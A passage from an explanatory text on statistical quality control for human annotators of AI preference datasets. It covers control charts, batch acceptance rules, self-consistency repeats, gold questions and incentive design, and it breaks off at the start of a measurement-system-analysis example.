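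The next step is the control limits. Saberi and colleagues follow an imaginary annotator whose average error in past work was 0.40 and whose estimated error in the first batch of a new job is 0.20. They weight the past by 0.434 and the new batch by 0.566:

$$0.434 \times 0.40 + 0.566 \times 0.20 = 0.287$$

The limits should be centred on 0.287. The weight on past work shrinks with each batch, reaching 0.087 by the fifth. Sigma is 0.08, the standard deviation of only two numbers, 0.40 and 0.287. The printed limits are 0.167 and 0.454, which are not centred on 0.287. The upper limit is 0.167 above the centre, so the printed lower limit is probably the half-width by mistake, and the correct lower limit is 0.120. The batch's error of 0.20 is inside the limits either way, so the annotator stays.

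The system removes an annotator whose error is outside these limits if the error is also outside a wider pair of limits, if the error in the previous batch was outside the inner limits too, or if the error has changed too much since that batch. In batch four, the imaginary annotator's error is outside the inner limits, but none of the three conditions applies. In batch five, the error is outside the wider limits, so the system removes the annotator.

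These rules could easily remove the wrong annotators. The limits are centred on each annotator's own average, so someone who is consistently wrong 40% of the time could stay within them. There is also a lower limit, so a sharp improvement can count against an annotator. For the second batch, the paper reports a sigma of 0.014, but the three values it lists give 0.076. Limits based on 0.014 would be about five times too narrow.

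The framework also omits the investigation that should follow a signal. If a confusing new guideline raised everybody's errors, the system would remove annotators. If the share of active annotators fell below a threshold such as 30%, a safeguard would bring back those with the lowest errors, but nobody would review the guideline. The 2019 paper supports its rules only with worked examples that use simulated labels and assumed error rates, and does not test whether they would improve a real dataset.

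### How much individual annotators change

A control chart for each annotator is useful only if annotators' work changes often enough to justify the false alarms. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) examined about nine million labels that annotators produced on Mechanical Turk over periods of three to nine months. The tasks were describing parts of images, writing questions and answers about them, and checking other people's answers.

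Accuracy changed little among annotators who completed at least 100 tasks. The average went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. A typical annotator's accuracy rose or fell by about three percentage points. Annotators' average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%.

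Hata and colleagues also varied the accuracy required for acceptance in an experiment with 1,134 annotators. A higher threshold did not make annotators more accurate. Those above it kept working as before, while those below it tended to leave. Strict acceptance rules may therefore improve a dataset mainly by changing who works on it.

These results favour careful screening at the start over a permanent chart for each annotator. But the tasks had fairly clear answers, and the study measured accuracy by majority vote. The annotators already had approval ratings of at least 95%, and the long-term analysis excluded people who left early. The study also provides little evidence about changes that affect a whole team, which a pooled chart could still detect.

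### What dataset papers report

The survey by Klie and colleagues shows that ordinary practice is far from formal process control. They used a list from November 2022 to collect 591 papers that introduced text datasets, and 314 of these reported human annotation or validation. They rated about 25% of the papers with human annotators as excellent, 45% as sufficient and 30% as subpar. Subpar papers reported, at most, combining several people's labels, with no agreement rate, error rate, inspection or other quality management.

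The ratings measure what papers report, so a team that checked its data carefully but didn't mention it would get a low rating. Klie alone assigned the ratings, though with repeated checks. The papers came from leading conferences and journals, so the sample probably makes quality practices look better than they are. The sample also predates most of today's preference datasets.

Klie and colleagues recommend working in cycles, in which a team labels a batch, evaluates it and fixes problems before starting the next. Only 22% of the surveyed papers with human annotators reported doing this. About 9% used gold questions, 18% trained their annotators and 8% gave them feedback. Klie and colleagues list stability, meaning that labels do not drift over time, as one of four aspects of quality, but they do not include control charts in their table of methods.

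Agreement was the most common measure, reported in 52% of these papers, but many researchers used it badly. About half gave a figure without interpreting it. Some used Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators, when more than two had labelled each item. Others described values below 0.3 as "reasonable", or borrowed verbal grades such as "substantial" from a scale for a different statistic.

Only 18% of the papers estimated an error rate, usually from too few items. The median sample was 200 items, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 items and reporting a confidence interval.

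Klie and colleagues use the TACRED dataset as their main example of why sample size matters, but it suggests that larger samples would not be enough. TACRED covers relations between people, organisations and other entities. Its creators inspected 300 labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, because the exact 95% interval for 20 errors in 300 runs only from about 4% to 10%. The first inspectors probably missed errors or applied a looser standard, and they could have done the same with 3,000 labels.

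### Safe RLHF's two-stage review

Published accounts of preference collection vary widely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), observes that technical reports often explain only partly, or not at all, why developers choose, instruct and check annotators as they do.

One of the more detailed procedures comes from Safe RLHF, a 2023 training method that uses separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The research team hired annotators through a local firm, tested about 200 candidates against its own answer key, and kept 70 who scored at least 90%. The firm's quality team first reviewed each finished batch. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of it and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. Two researchers had to approve a rejection. The two teams also met often, sometimes daily, to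 resolve ambiguous cases.

This is acceptance sampling, though it isn't called that. Under the 10% rule, its strictness depends on the batch size, which the appendix does not give. Suppose the researchers would disagree with 20% of the labels in a batch. If the batch has 100 labels, they check ten and allow one disagreement, so it has a 36% chance of passing. If it has 1,000 labels, they check 100 and allow ten disagreements, and the chance is below 1%.

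The project's annotators agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments. These rates are lower than the inspection results would suggest, because two annotators who each match the researchers' own choices on 90% of the same items must match each other on at least 80%. The researchers may have approved choices they would not have made themselves, as the medical coding reviewers did when they could see the original code. Or the firm's first review may have corrected many labels before the researchers saw them.

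Safe RLHF also gives an example of improving the system instead of the annotators. When annotators gave a single preference combining helpfulness and harmlessness, they agreed only 62% of the time, and the researchers' average approval fell from at least 90% to below 80%. Asking two separate questions improved both figures. Part of the gain may have come from the questions being easier, but the conflict between the two goals was a common cause in Deming's sense.

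### Batch checks in recent projects

*MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, has a similar rule with a larger sample. Inspectors check a random 20% of each batch, and if more than 10% of those labels are wrong, a different annotator relabels the whole batch. For a batch of 100 with 20% errors, the larger sample lowers the chance of accepting it from 36% to 18%. Changing annotators helps if the first one was careless or had misunderstood the task, but if the instructions are unclear, the second may well repeat the errors.

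*StoryAlign* (2026), which collected scores for competing AI-written stories, reviewed a random sample after every 50 groups of annotations. Its description of these checks gives neither the sample size nor a threshold for rework, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a bad batch would pass.

Some projects instead focus their checks on disagreements. For *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of AI judges, two annotators decided whether each answer followed its instructions. A third person inspected every disagreement and about a third of the remaining cases. The first two agreed 92% of the time, but kappa was only 0.67. Those figures imply that chance would have produced about 76% agreement, probably because most answers followed the instructions.

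In a later step, annotators reviewed the existing judgments and agreed with the final ones 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. This agreement is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because reviewers who see a judgment tend to accept it.

*ReportLogic* (2026), which compared AI-written research reports, monitored agreement among three annotators throughout the work. An expert settled cases that had no majority or were truly ambiguous. A control chart could use this data, but *ReportLogic* does not describe limits for deciding when a change in agreement needs investigation.

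*MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural AI answers sound in 47 languages, paid more attention to causes. Its staff compared each vendor's labels with expert answers, wrote quality reports for each one, and looked for systematic errors. They also kept a log of difficult questions about the guidelines and held weekly sessions with vendor annotators.

The report on the Polish language models *PLLuM* (2025) describes a compulsory calibration phase for preference annotators. Only those who agreed sufficiently with expert labels could go on to live work. Calibration measures each annotator's initial agreement with the experts, but detecting later drift would require repeating the comparison.

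*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced a large preference dataset called Community Alignment, describes checks on annotators that continued after their training. During the main phase, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in writing. The project removed more than 350 people who failed several checks, including some who had pasted in text or appeared to have used AI to write their reasons. Written reasons are useful for checking preference data because a reviewer can judge whether someone engaged with the answers without sharing their preferences.

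| Project | What reviewers checked | What triggered action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | At least 10% of each batch | Less than 90% agreement | Rejection, if two researchers approved |
| *MultiWorldBench* | Random 20% of each batch | More than 10% errors | Relabelling by another annotator |
| *StoryAlign* | Random sample after every 50 groups | No threshold specified | Not specified |
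| *IF-RewardBench* | All disagreements and a third of the rest | An error found on inspection | Correction |
| *ReportLogic* | Cases without clear agreement | No majority or real ambiguity | Decision by an expert |
| *MENLO* | Vendor labels against expert answers | Systematic errors | Correction with the vendor |
| *Cultivating Pluralism* | Reasons for 28% of choices | Repeated poor or dishonest reasons | Removal of the annotator |

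None of these procedures comes with results by batch or week. A reader can learn the rule, but usually not how many batches failed it or whether quality improved after a correction.

### Filters that resemble control limits

Several projects use statistical cut-offs that resemble control limits but serve a different purpose. In *XPASS-Vis* (2026), annotators rated the attractiveness of images and videos, and rated some of them twice. The project flagged anyone whose two ratings of the same item differed, on average, by more than the group's mean difference plus 2.5 standard deviations. It also flagged people who answered too quickly too often, and in all it excluded 16 of 145 annotators. Unlike a control chart, the consistency rule compares people with one another after the work is finished. If everyone became less consistent in the third week, the mean difference and the cut-off would both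 rise, and the rule might flag nobody.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected judgments of AI-generated images, flagged annotators for unusual behaviour, much as Feldman and Bernstein had proposed. The warning signs included spending less than 20 minutes in total, writing fewer than two comments and choosing "not harmful" more than 35 times. Reviewers then read each flagged annotator's submissions to see whether the behaviour had a reasonable explanation. Investigating before acting is good process-control practice, and it was especially important here because someone who often chooses "not harmful" may sincerely hold that view. But the thresholds were fixed numbers, not derived from a stable baseline.

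Filtering can also make a dataset look better without improving anyone's work. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) started with 1,149,144 labels and kept 431,800. The project first removed annotators who failed simple checks, gave the same answer too often or usually disagreed with the majority, then discarded questionnaires with low agreement. Average Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among any number of annotators, rose from 0.286 to 0.550. Some of that rise was inevitable because the filtering selected for agreement. The remaining labels may be more reliable, but they may also contain fewer close calls and minority opinions.

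*Omni-Reward* (2025) discarded 38% of its samples, 23% because the written criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific and 15% because annotators could not agree on a preferred answer. A team that tracked the share discarded because of poor criteria each week could tell whether its criteria were improving and correct the writing process before paying for more labels.

Two searches of arXiv, a repository of research papers, found no published control chart from a preference-collection pipeline. The searches did not cover company websites, news coverage or the leading laboratories' model reports, so they are only weak evidence that none has been published. Developers may also use control charts internally without publishing them.

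## Monitoring annotators when there is no correct answer

Most checks in published preference projects compare an annotator's labels with a reviewer's, the majority's or an answer key, so a difference in taste can look like poor work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore try to measure how carefully an annotator works, which doesn't require a correct answer.

### Agreement with an expert

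In this model, an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of the answer pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. This share is the annotator's commitment level, and the model assumes it is the same for easy and hard pairs. When judging a pair carefully, the annotator chooses answer A with probability $p$, the share of the population that would prefer A.

Suppose an expert labels the same pair and chooses A with probability $p_e$. If the annotator flipped a coin, the two labels match half the time. If the annotator was careful, both people choose A with probability $p\,p_e$ and both choose B with probability $(1-p)(1-p_e)$. These add up to $\frac{1}{2} + 2(p-\frac{1}{2})(p_e-\frac{1}{2})$. Weighting the two cases by $1-\eta$ and $\eta$ gives:

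$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Over many pairs, the expected agreement rate is $(1+\bar c\,\eta)/2$, where $\bar c$ is the average of $c$. For each pair, $c$ measures how strong the annotator's and the expert's preferences are and how well they align. If both would choose A with probability 0.9, $c$ is 0.64, and a fully committed annotator matches the expert 82% of the time. If both would choose A with probability 0.6, $c$ is 0.04 and the match rate is 52%, so a careful annotator matches the expert barely more often than one who flips coins. If the annotator leans towards A and the expert towards B, $c$ is negative, and more care produces fewer matches.

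HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, provides a rough real-world value for $\bar c$. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and its annotators, which implies that $\bar c$ was 0.26 if the annotators were fully committed and higher if they were careless on some pairs.

### How many labels the expert must check

Liu and colleagues consider a company that wants to distinguish annotators with a commitment level of at least $\eta_1$, say 0.95, from those at or below $\eta_0$, say 0.8. It can make two mistakes, passing a careless annotator or failing a careful one. However clever the test, the probabilities of these two mistakes add up to at least:

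$$\frac{1}{2}\,e^{-nD}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels checked, and $D$ measures how different the two kinds of annotator look on a single label. When most pairs are close calls, $D$ is tiny and the floor falls slowly as $n$ grows.

Liu and colleagues calculated this floor for four preference datasets. For three of them (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), bringing the combined risk down to a reasonable level takes roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. The fourth, from the Skywork project, needs far fewer because its preferences are mostly clear. In one of the unclear pairs in HelpSteer, both answers to "What is the history of the bed?" go from simple ancient platforms to adjustable modern beds.

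These numbers are optimistic because the calculation assumes the inspector knows the true value of $p$ for every pair. The values of $p$ are in fact estimates from reward models or from scores for each answer, since nobody had asked a large population about each pair. The ranking of the datasets is therefore more trustworthy than the exact counts.

If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to relabel a few hundred of them to assess the annotator every week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to annotate instead, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

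A test that uses only matches and mismatches needs even more labels. With $\bar c$ = 0.5, a fall in $\eta$ from 1 to 0.8 lowers the expected agreement rate from 0.75 to 0.70. To distinguish those rates with a 5% risk of each type of error, the expert would have to check about 860 labels. A three-sigma chart with 200 pairs per batch takes about ten batches to detect the same fall.

### Asking the same person twice

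Liu and colleagues propose monitoring self-consistency instead, by hiding duplicates of some pairs in an annotator's work. The annotator's own earlier answers replace the expert's as the reference, so differences in taste between people no longer matter.

If the annotator flipped a coin, the labels match half the time. A careful annotator may also change their mind, and the model gives this a probability of $\delta/2$. The expected self-consistency is then:

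$$\eta\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2}\right) + (1-\eta)\,\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1+\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

This is the expert formula with $1-\delta$ in place of $\bar c$. Repeats therefore give more information per item when $1-\delta > \bar c$.

With $\delta$ = 0.1, a fall in $\eta$ from 1 to 0.8 lowers self-consistency from 0.95 to 0.86. For a batch of 200 repeats, the lower three-sigma limit is 0.904, so the chart signals at 180 or fewer matches. An annotator at 0.86 averages 172 matches and would trigger a signal in the first batch about 96% of the time. Distinguishing the two rates with a 5% risk each of a false alarm and a miss would take about 110 repeats, compared with 860 expert checks.

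The next table repeats the calculation for other values, with 200 items per batch throughout.

| Check | Match rate at $\eta$ = 1 | Match rate at $\eta$ = 0.8 | Chance that a batch signals after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, $\bar c$ = 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1% |
| Expert, $\bar c$ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Repeats, $\delta$ = 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.89 | Over 99% |
| Repeats, $\delta$ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 96% |
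| Repeats, $\delta$ = 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 39% |
| Repeats, $\delta$ = 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 4% |

Two hundred repeats would add 20% to the work of someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week. Fifty would add only 5%, and with $\delta$ = 0.1 they would detect the same fall in about 40% of batches, so detection would take two and a half batches on average.

### How consistent are careful people?

The case for repeats depends on $\delta$ being small. Liu and colleagues argue that $\delta$ should be small because a fully committed annotator should be stable over time, but they did not measure it. Their main simulations of payment schemes set $\delta$ to 0.02, and their sensitivity tests stop at 0.20.

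In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, chatbot users favoured the same answer in 68% of repeats after three days, which suggests a much larger $\delta$. If all of them were fully committed, $\delta$ was 0.64, and if they judged 90% of pairs carefully, it was still 0.60. These estimates may be too high, because the study let people answer "about the same" and apparently counted a repeat with that answer as a mismatch. A forced choice would have turned some of those cases into matches. The sample was also small, but even a true rate of 78%, near the top of the plausible range, would put $\delta$ at 0.44.

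Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain such figures, since Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent ratings persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

A large $\delta$ doesn't automatically favour the expert, because pairs that leave one person undecided often divide other people too. With $\delta = 0.64$, $1-\delta$ is 0.36, which is still above the 0.26 estimated for HH-RLHF. These numbers come from different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that repeats have a modest advantage, rather than the overwhelming one in the simulations.

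The choice between expert comparisons and repeated questions depends on whether preferences vary more between people or within one person. An annotator with the 68% self-consistency gives their usual answer 80% of the time. A perfectly consistent expert who always shares the annotator's usual preference would match 80% of their labels, giving $\bar c$ = 0.6 and making the expert more informative than repeats. If the expert shared that preference on only 80% of pairs, $\bar c$ would fall to 0.36 and the two checks would be equally informative. If the expert shared it on fewer pairs, repeats would be more informative. Experts are therefore better suited to questions with a widely accepted standard, such as whether code runs, and repeats to questions of taste.

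*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* gives some evidence that annotators can be consistent with themselves even when they disagree with each other. When its annotators rated how alike two AI answers were overall, the rank correlation between annotators was only 0.47. When the same people rated a pair again, their scores changed by an average of a third of a point or less on a five-point scale. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, though, and the average change would also tend to be small if people mostly used the middle of the scale.

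$\delta$ also complicates the interpretation of a single annotator's result. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of commitment from the observed match rate $\bar A$:

$$\hat\eta = \frac{2\bar A - 1}{1-\delta}$$

If an annotator matches on 86% of repeats, the estimate is 0.8 when $\delta$ is 0.1, 0.9 when it is 0.2, and 1.0 when it is 0.28. The annotator could be careless on a fifth of the pairs, or always careful but sometimes change their mind. A control chart partly avoids this problem because it compares annotators with their own past and doesn't need a value for $\delta$, but $\delta$ has to stay constant. If people are less consistent on close calls, as seems likely, a batch with more close calls would lower self-consistency just as it lowers agreement between annotators.

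### Memory, recognition and shortcuts

The formula also assumes that a careless annotator flips a new coin each time. This excludes annotators who remember a careless label and repeat it, recognise a duplicate and look up the earlier answer, or follow a consistent shortcut. The formula further assumes that $\eta$ is the same for all items, which excludes annotators who recognise the repeats and take extra care over them.

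Suppose an annotator's commitment has fallen to 0.8, but they recognise half of the repeats and give the earlier label again. With $\delta$ = 0.1, self-consistency is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.86 = 0.93$, which is inside the control limits, and the chance of a signal per batch drops from 96% to about 7%.

How often people remember their labels is uncertain. Wu asked 50 paid participants on Prolific to choose between AI answers and justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the rejected answer as the participant's choice. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. If people often miss a swap moments after choosing, they seem unlikely to remember hundreds of labels for days. But noticing a swap is a different task from recognising a familiar pair, and the page didn't show the two answers side by side. Some participants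 also gave reasons that fitted their original choice without reporting a swap, so they may have remembered more than they said.

Teams can make it harder for annotators to recognize a repeated pair by waiting longer between the two labels and changing how the pair looks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* reversed the order of the two answers on its repeats. Reversing the order also exposes annotators who choose by position. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer would be perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same, but would contradict their first label every time if it were reversed.

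Reversal does not expose shortcuts based on content. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer will match on every repeat, so switching from careful work to this shortcut would raise self-consistency from 0.95 to 1. With 200 repeats, the chart's upper limit is 0.996, so a perfect score is a signal and a reason to look at the labels. A careful annotator with $\delta$ = 0.1 would get a perfect score only about once in 28,000 batches. Comparison with an expert's labels would also reveal the shortcut. If the expert prefers the longer answer 60% of the time, agreement would drop from 0.75 to 0.60, and a chart with 200 checks would signal in the first batch about 95% of the time.

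A check that rewards consistency can also favour annotators who secretly give their work to a chatbot. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person and GPT-4o each sorted the same news articles by topic twice. Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was about 0.80 for the person and 0.93 for GPT-4o. News topics are more clear-cut than preferences, so the figures for preference data may differ.

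*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how robots should behave around people, repeated 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for each participant and gave people with more consistent answers more weight in the final results. It aimed to reduce noise without penalising unusual preferences, which is a good reason to use self-consistency instead of agreement with the majority. But anyone who answered by a mechanical rule would have received a high weight. Twenty repeats is also a small sample. If each scenario had produced a single yes-or-no match, an annotator with a true consistency rate of 0.95 would average 19 matches and one with a rate of 0.86 would average about 17. Participants judged several possible actions per scenario, which provides more data, although those judgments are probably not independent.

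The formula makes another simplification that works in the method's favour. It treats each repeated pair as careful or careless as a whole. If the annotator's attention varies independently on the two occasions, both labels are careful with probability $\eta^2$, and self-consistency is:

$$\frac{1+\eta^2(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With $\eta$ = 0.8 and $\delta$ = 0.1, this is 0.79 instead of 0.86, so a chart would detect the fall even sooner. But anyone who put 0.79 into the original formula would estimate a commitment level of 0.64 and judge the annotator too harshly.

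*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to check an annotator's consistency without showing the same pair twice. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. Someone who chooses at random will break this rule in a quarter of sets of three. Someone with a firm ranking who chooses at random on a fifth of comparisons will break it in 9% of sets, while repeated pairs with the same independent lapses would show mismatches 18% of the time. The check is therefore less sensitive than repeating pairs, but it gives the annotator no repeated pair to recognise, and the third comparison is new training data. It needs three answers to the same prompt, and it cannot detect the length shortcut either, because ranking by length is transitive. The proposal is theoretical and has no trial with annotators.

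### Choosing gold questions

Gold questions fit the same model. If everyone, including whoever wrote the answer key, would choose the same answer, $c$ is 1 and an annotator's expected score is $(1+\eta)/2$. Each question then gives as much information as a repeat with $\delta = 0$, and an annotator can't pass by repeating an earlier mistake.

This is why Liu and colleagues, in their companion paper on gold questions, require the answers to be highly certain. They also require gold questions to look like ordinary items, so that annotators can't spot the test and save their effort for it.

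To find such questions in a large dataset, they use a reward model, whose scores give $\hat p$, the predicted chance that people prefer A. The certainty of a pair is:

$$2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The pairs with the highest certainty become candidate gold questions, and experts can remove unsuitable ones. Because the candidates come from the dataset, they look like the other pairs in it. Liu and colleagues recommend using from a few tens to a hundred gold questions, because annotators can more easily identify and share a smaller set.

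On most of the six preference datasets tested, the reward model's prediction matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Two other reward models produced a similar pattern. One of the six datasets, UltraFeedback, contains labels from GPT-4 rather than people, so the result there shows only that two AI systems agree.

An accuracy somewhat above 90% is good enough for a list of candidates but too low for a strict test. If careful annotators match the key on 95% of gold questions, only 36% of them will get 20 out of 20 right, so a project that discards anyone who misses one would lose nearly two-thirds of them. The project therefore needs both the expert review and a pass mark that allows for some misses.

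A reward model may also have learned annotators' biases. If it favours long answers, the longer answer will be marked correct on many of the chosen gold questions, and an annotator who always picks the longer answer will pass. A team could prevent this by choosing gold questions so that the shorter answer is correct on about half of them.

### The Prolific experiment

Liu and colleagues compared their gold questions with a standard survey technique, the attention check, in an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each annotator chose the safer answer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, two of which were checks. For 45 annotators, the checks were ordinary-looking gold questions selected with a reward model. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified the pair as an attention check and told them which answer to select. Everyone received a base payment and knew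 they would earn a bonus of half that amount only if they passed the check.

The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs, using the dataset's own labels as the key.

| Type of check | Accuracy of people who passed both checks | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

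Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions are better at identifying good annotators. The direction makes sense, since a person who skims can still notice an explicit instruction. But with seven pairs per person, one mistake lowers a person's score by 14 points, which is more than either gap. The gaps differ by 4.1 points, and chance variation alone would give that difference a standard error of more than five points, even if half of each group had failed, the split that allows the most precise comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that one type of check works better than the other.

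Two questions are also a weak test of an individual. A person who clicks at random passes both questions 25% of the time, and someone with a commitment level of 0.8 passes both 81% of the time.

The experiment provides even less evidence about difficult preferences. The researchers needed to measure accuracy, so they chose seven ordinary pairs for which a reward model was more than 90% confident in the recorded choice. They showed that people who do badly on very clear pairs also tend to do worse on other fairly clear ones. This could reflect inattention or a different understanding of "safer".

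Suppose half of a project's pairs are hard, and an annotator judges the easy ones carefully but flips a coin on the hard ones. They will pass every easy gold question. Because the formula assumes commitment is the same for all pairs, it will estimate their commitment level as 1 when it is really 0.5. Repeats drawn at random from the ordinary work would include hard pairs, and the annotator's answers would match only about 73% of the time with $\delta$ = 0.1, instead of 95%.

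| Annotator's behaviour | Repeats | Easy gold questions | Expert's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Matches fall to 50% | Score falls to 50% | Agreement falls to 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | Visible if the order is reversed | Visible if keys vary in position | Agreement falls to 50% if the order is random |
| Always picks the longer answer | Matches rise to 100% | Visible if some keys are shorter | Visible if the expert often prefers shorter answers |
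| Guesses only on hard pairs | Matches fall | No change | Small fall |
| Has unusual but stable tastes | No change | No change | False alarm |

### When annotators respond to the test

Textbook calculations of error rates assume that the person being inspected behaves the same way whatever the test. Annotators who can earn a bonus have a reason to adjust their effort to the test. Both papers by Liu and colleagues analyse this as a principal-agent problem, in which a company (the principal) pays an annotator (the agent) whose effort it cannot observe. The company announces a pay rule, and the annotator then chooses how hard to work to get the best balance of pay and effort.

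If an annotator's effort stays fixed at a level safely above the pass mark, the chance of failing by bad luck shrinks exponentially as the company checks more items. But an annotator who notices this can put in slightly less effort and still be fairly sure of the bonus. Checking more items makes the test more accurate, which lets the annotator work closer to the pass mark, so the chance of failure falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of items checked.

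For example, suppose the company pays a bonus for matching on at least 86% of repeats, the expected rate for a commitment level of 0.8 with $\delta$ = 0.1. Suppose also that each additional careful label takes the same effort, and that the total effort of going from pure coin-flipping to full care would exactly offset the value of the bonus to the annotator. We can then calculate the annotator's best choice exactly.

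| Repeats | Best commitment level | Chance of missing the bonus | The same chance if commitment stayed at 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 0.90 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 0.88 | 1.3% | 0.01% |

Quadrupling the number of repeats makes the test far more accurate, but the annotator responds by putting in less effort, which offsets some of the benefit. To keep commitment at 0.92, the company would have to raise the pass mark as it adds repeats. A control chart has a related weakness if annotators know its limits and the team recalculates them from recent batches, because the limits can shift along with a slow decline in performance.

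Paying in proportion to the match rate, with no pass mark, makes better use of the data. Liu and colleagues compare each pay rule with an ideal in which the company can see commitment directly. With $n$ checks, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ under a bonus and $1/n$ under proportional pay. Quadrupling the checks therefore cuts the loss to a quarter under proportional pay but only to a little under half under a bonus. They prove that no pay rule can shrink the loss faster than proportional pay does. The companion paper notes that a bonus has one advantage, because the pass mark gives the company clearer control over the level of effort.

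These results concern annotators who dislike uncertain pay, as most people do. An annotator who cared only about average earnings wouldn't mind luck in the test, and a suitable proportional rule would reach the ideal with any number of checks.

A company wouldn't know in advance how annotators value money and effort, so Liu and colleagues also simulated a company that learns by trying different bonuses and pass marks over 1,500 rounds, each with 100 repeats and $\delta$ = 0.02. The best available option set the pass mark at 85% matches, equivalent to a commitment level of 0.71, and the simulated annotator settled at 0.82 to leave a safety margin. The learning method ended up earning the company 99.6% of what this option would have earned. But the simulated annotator always responded to the same offer in the same way, and nobody has tested these pay rules for repeats on real annotators.

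Payment also makes it less plausible that careless annotators choose at random. Under either pay rule, someone who always chooses the longer answer would get the maximum payment for matching labels with almost no effort. The model excludes this strategy, but paying annotators for consistency gives them a strong reason to find it. It would be safer to base bonuses on gold questions, including some whose correct answer is the shorter one, and to use repeats only for control charts.

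## Tracing disagreement to its causes

The agreement rate looks the same on a control chart whether annotators have stopped reading or the answers have become harder to compare. To find out which it is, a team needs root-cause analysis. This usually starts with stratification, or splitting the data into groups to see where the change occurred. For preference pairs, the useful ways to split the data are by item type, annotator, time, guideline version and labelling interface version.

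The team then counts the disagreements in each group and ranks the groups from most to fewest. This Pareto count often shows that a few groups account for most of the disagreements. Those groups suggest a candidate cause. To test it, the team changes one thing for a randomly chosen half of the work and compares the halves. If agreement recovers only in the half with the change, the team extends the change to everyone and keeps charting to check that the improvement lasts. Some signals remain unexplained, as Maryland's exam panel found.

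Tracing disagreement to its causes depends on records that many projects don't keep. Pandita and Welty (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, note that standard evaluations of AI models usually have three to five ratings per item and no persistent identifier for each rater. Without those identifiers, analysts can't stratify the data by rater.

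### Listing causes is not testing them

A cause-and-effect diagram, or fishbone, helps a team list possible causes. The problem goes at the head of the fish, the bones are broad categories such as people, instructions, tools and materials, and specific causes branch off them.

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes many causes that could go on such a diagram. The researchers interviewed 20 experts about labelling road scenes for automated driving and identified 18 types of error. The causes included fatigue, ambiguous instructions, poor onboarding of new annotators, and automatic labels that people trusted too much. One interviewee argued that annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages of guidelines. The study records what experts believe goes wrong but doesn't measure how often each cause produces an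 error.

The "five whys" is a quicker method from Toyota. A team asks why a problem occurred, then asks why about each answer, until it has asked about five times. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) applies the method to a hospital patient who received someone else's medication. In one chain of answers, nobody checked the patient's wristband because it was missing, it was missing because the printer was broken, the printer was broken because a label had jammed, and the label had jammed because the printer was badly designed. Another team could start from two patients with similar names sharing a room and end at a culture of "just get the job done". A full diagram of the same incident had 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes.

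Card wants hospitals to stop using the five whys to investigate accidents. Even NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022), a guide to the technique, describes the result as a "very superficial review". Both the fishbone and the five whys produce hypotheses, and a convincing chain of answers is not evidence that any of the answers is true.

### Splitting the variation in ratings

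Measurement system analysis estimates how much of the variation in a set of measurements comes from the measurement process. Several people each measure the same items more than once. The analyst separates real differences between items from repeatability, which is the variation when one person measures the same item again, and reproducibility, which is the variation between people.

Suppose two annotators each rate four answers twice on a ten-point scale.

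| Answer | Annotator X | Annotator Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 9 | 6, 6 |
| 2 | 5, 7 | 6, 4 |
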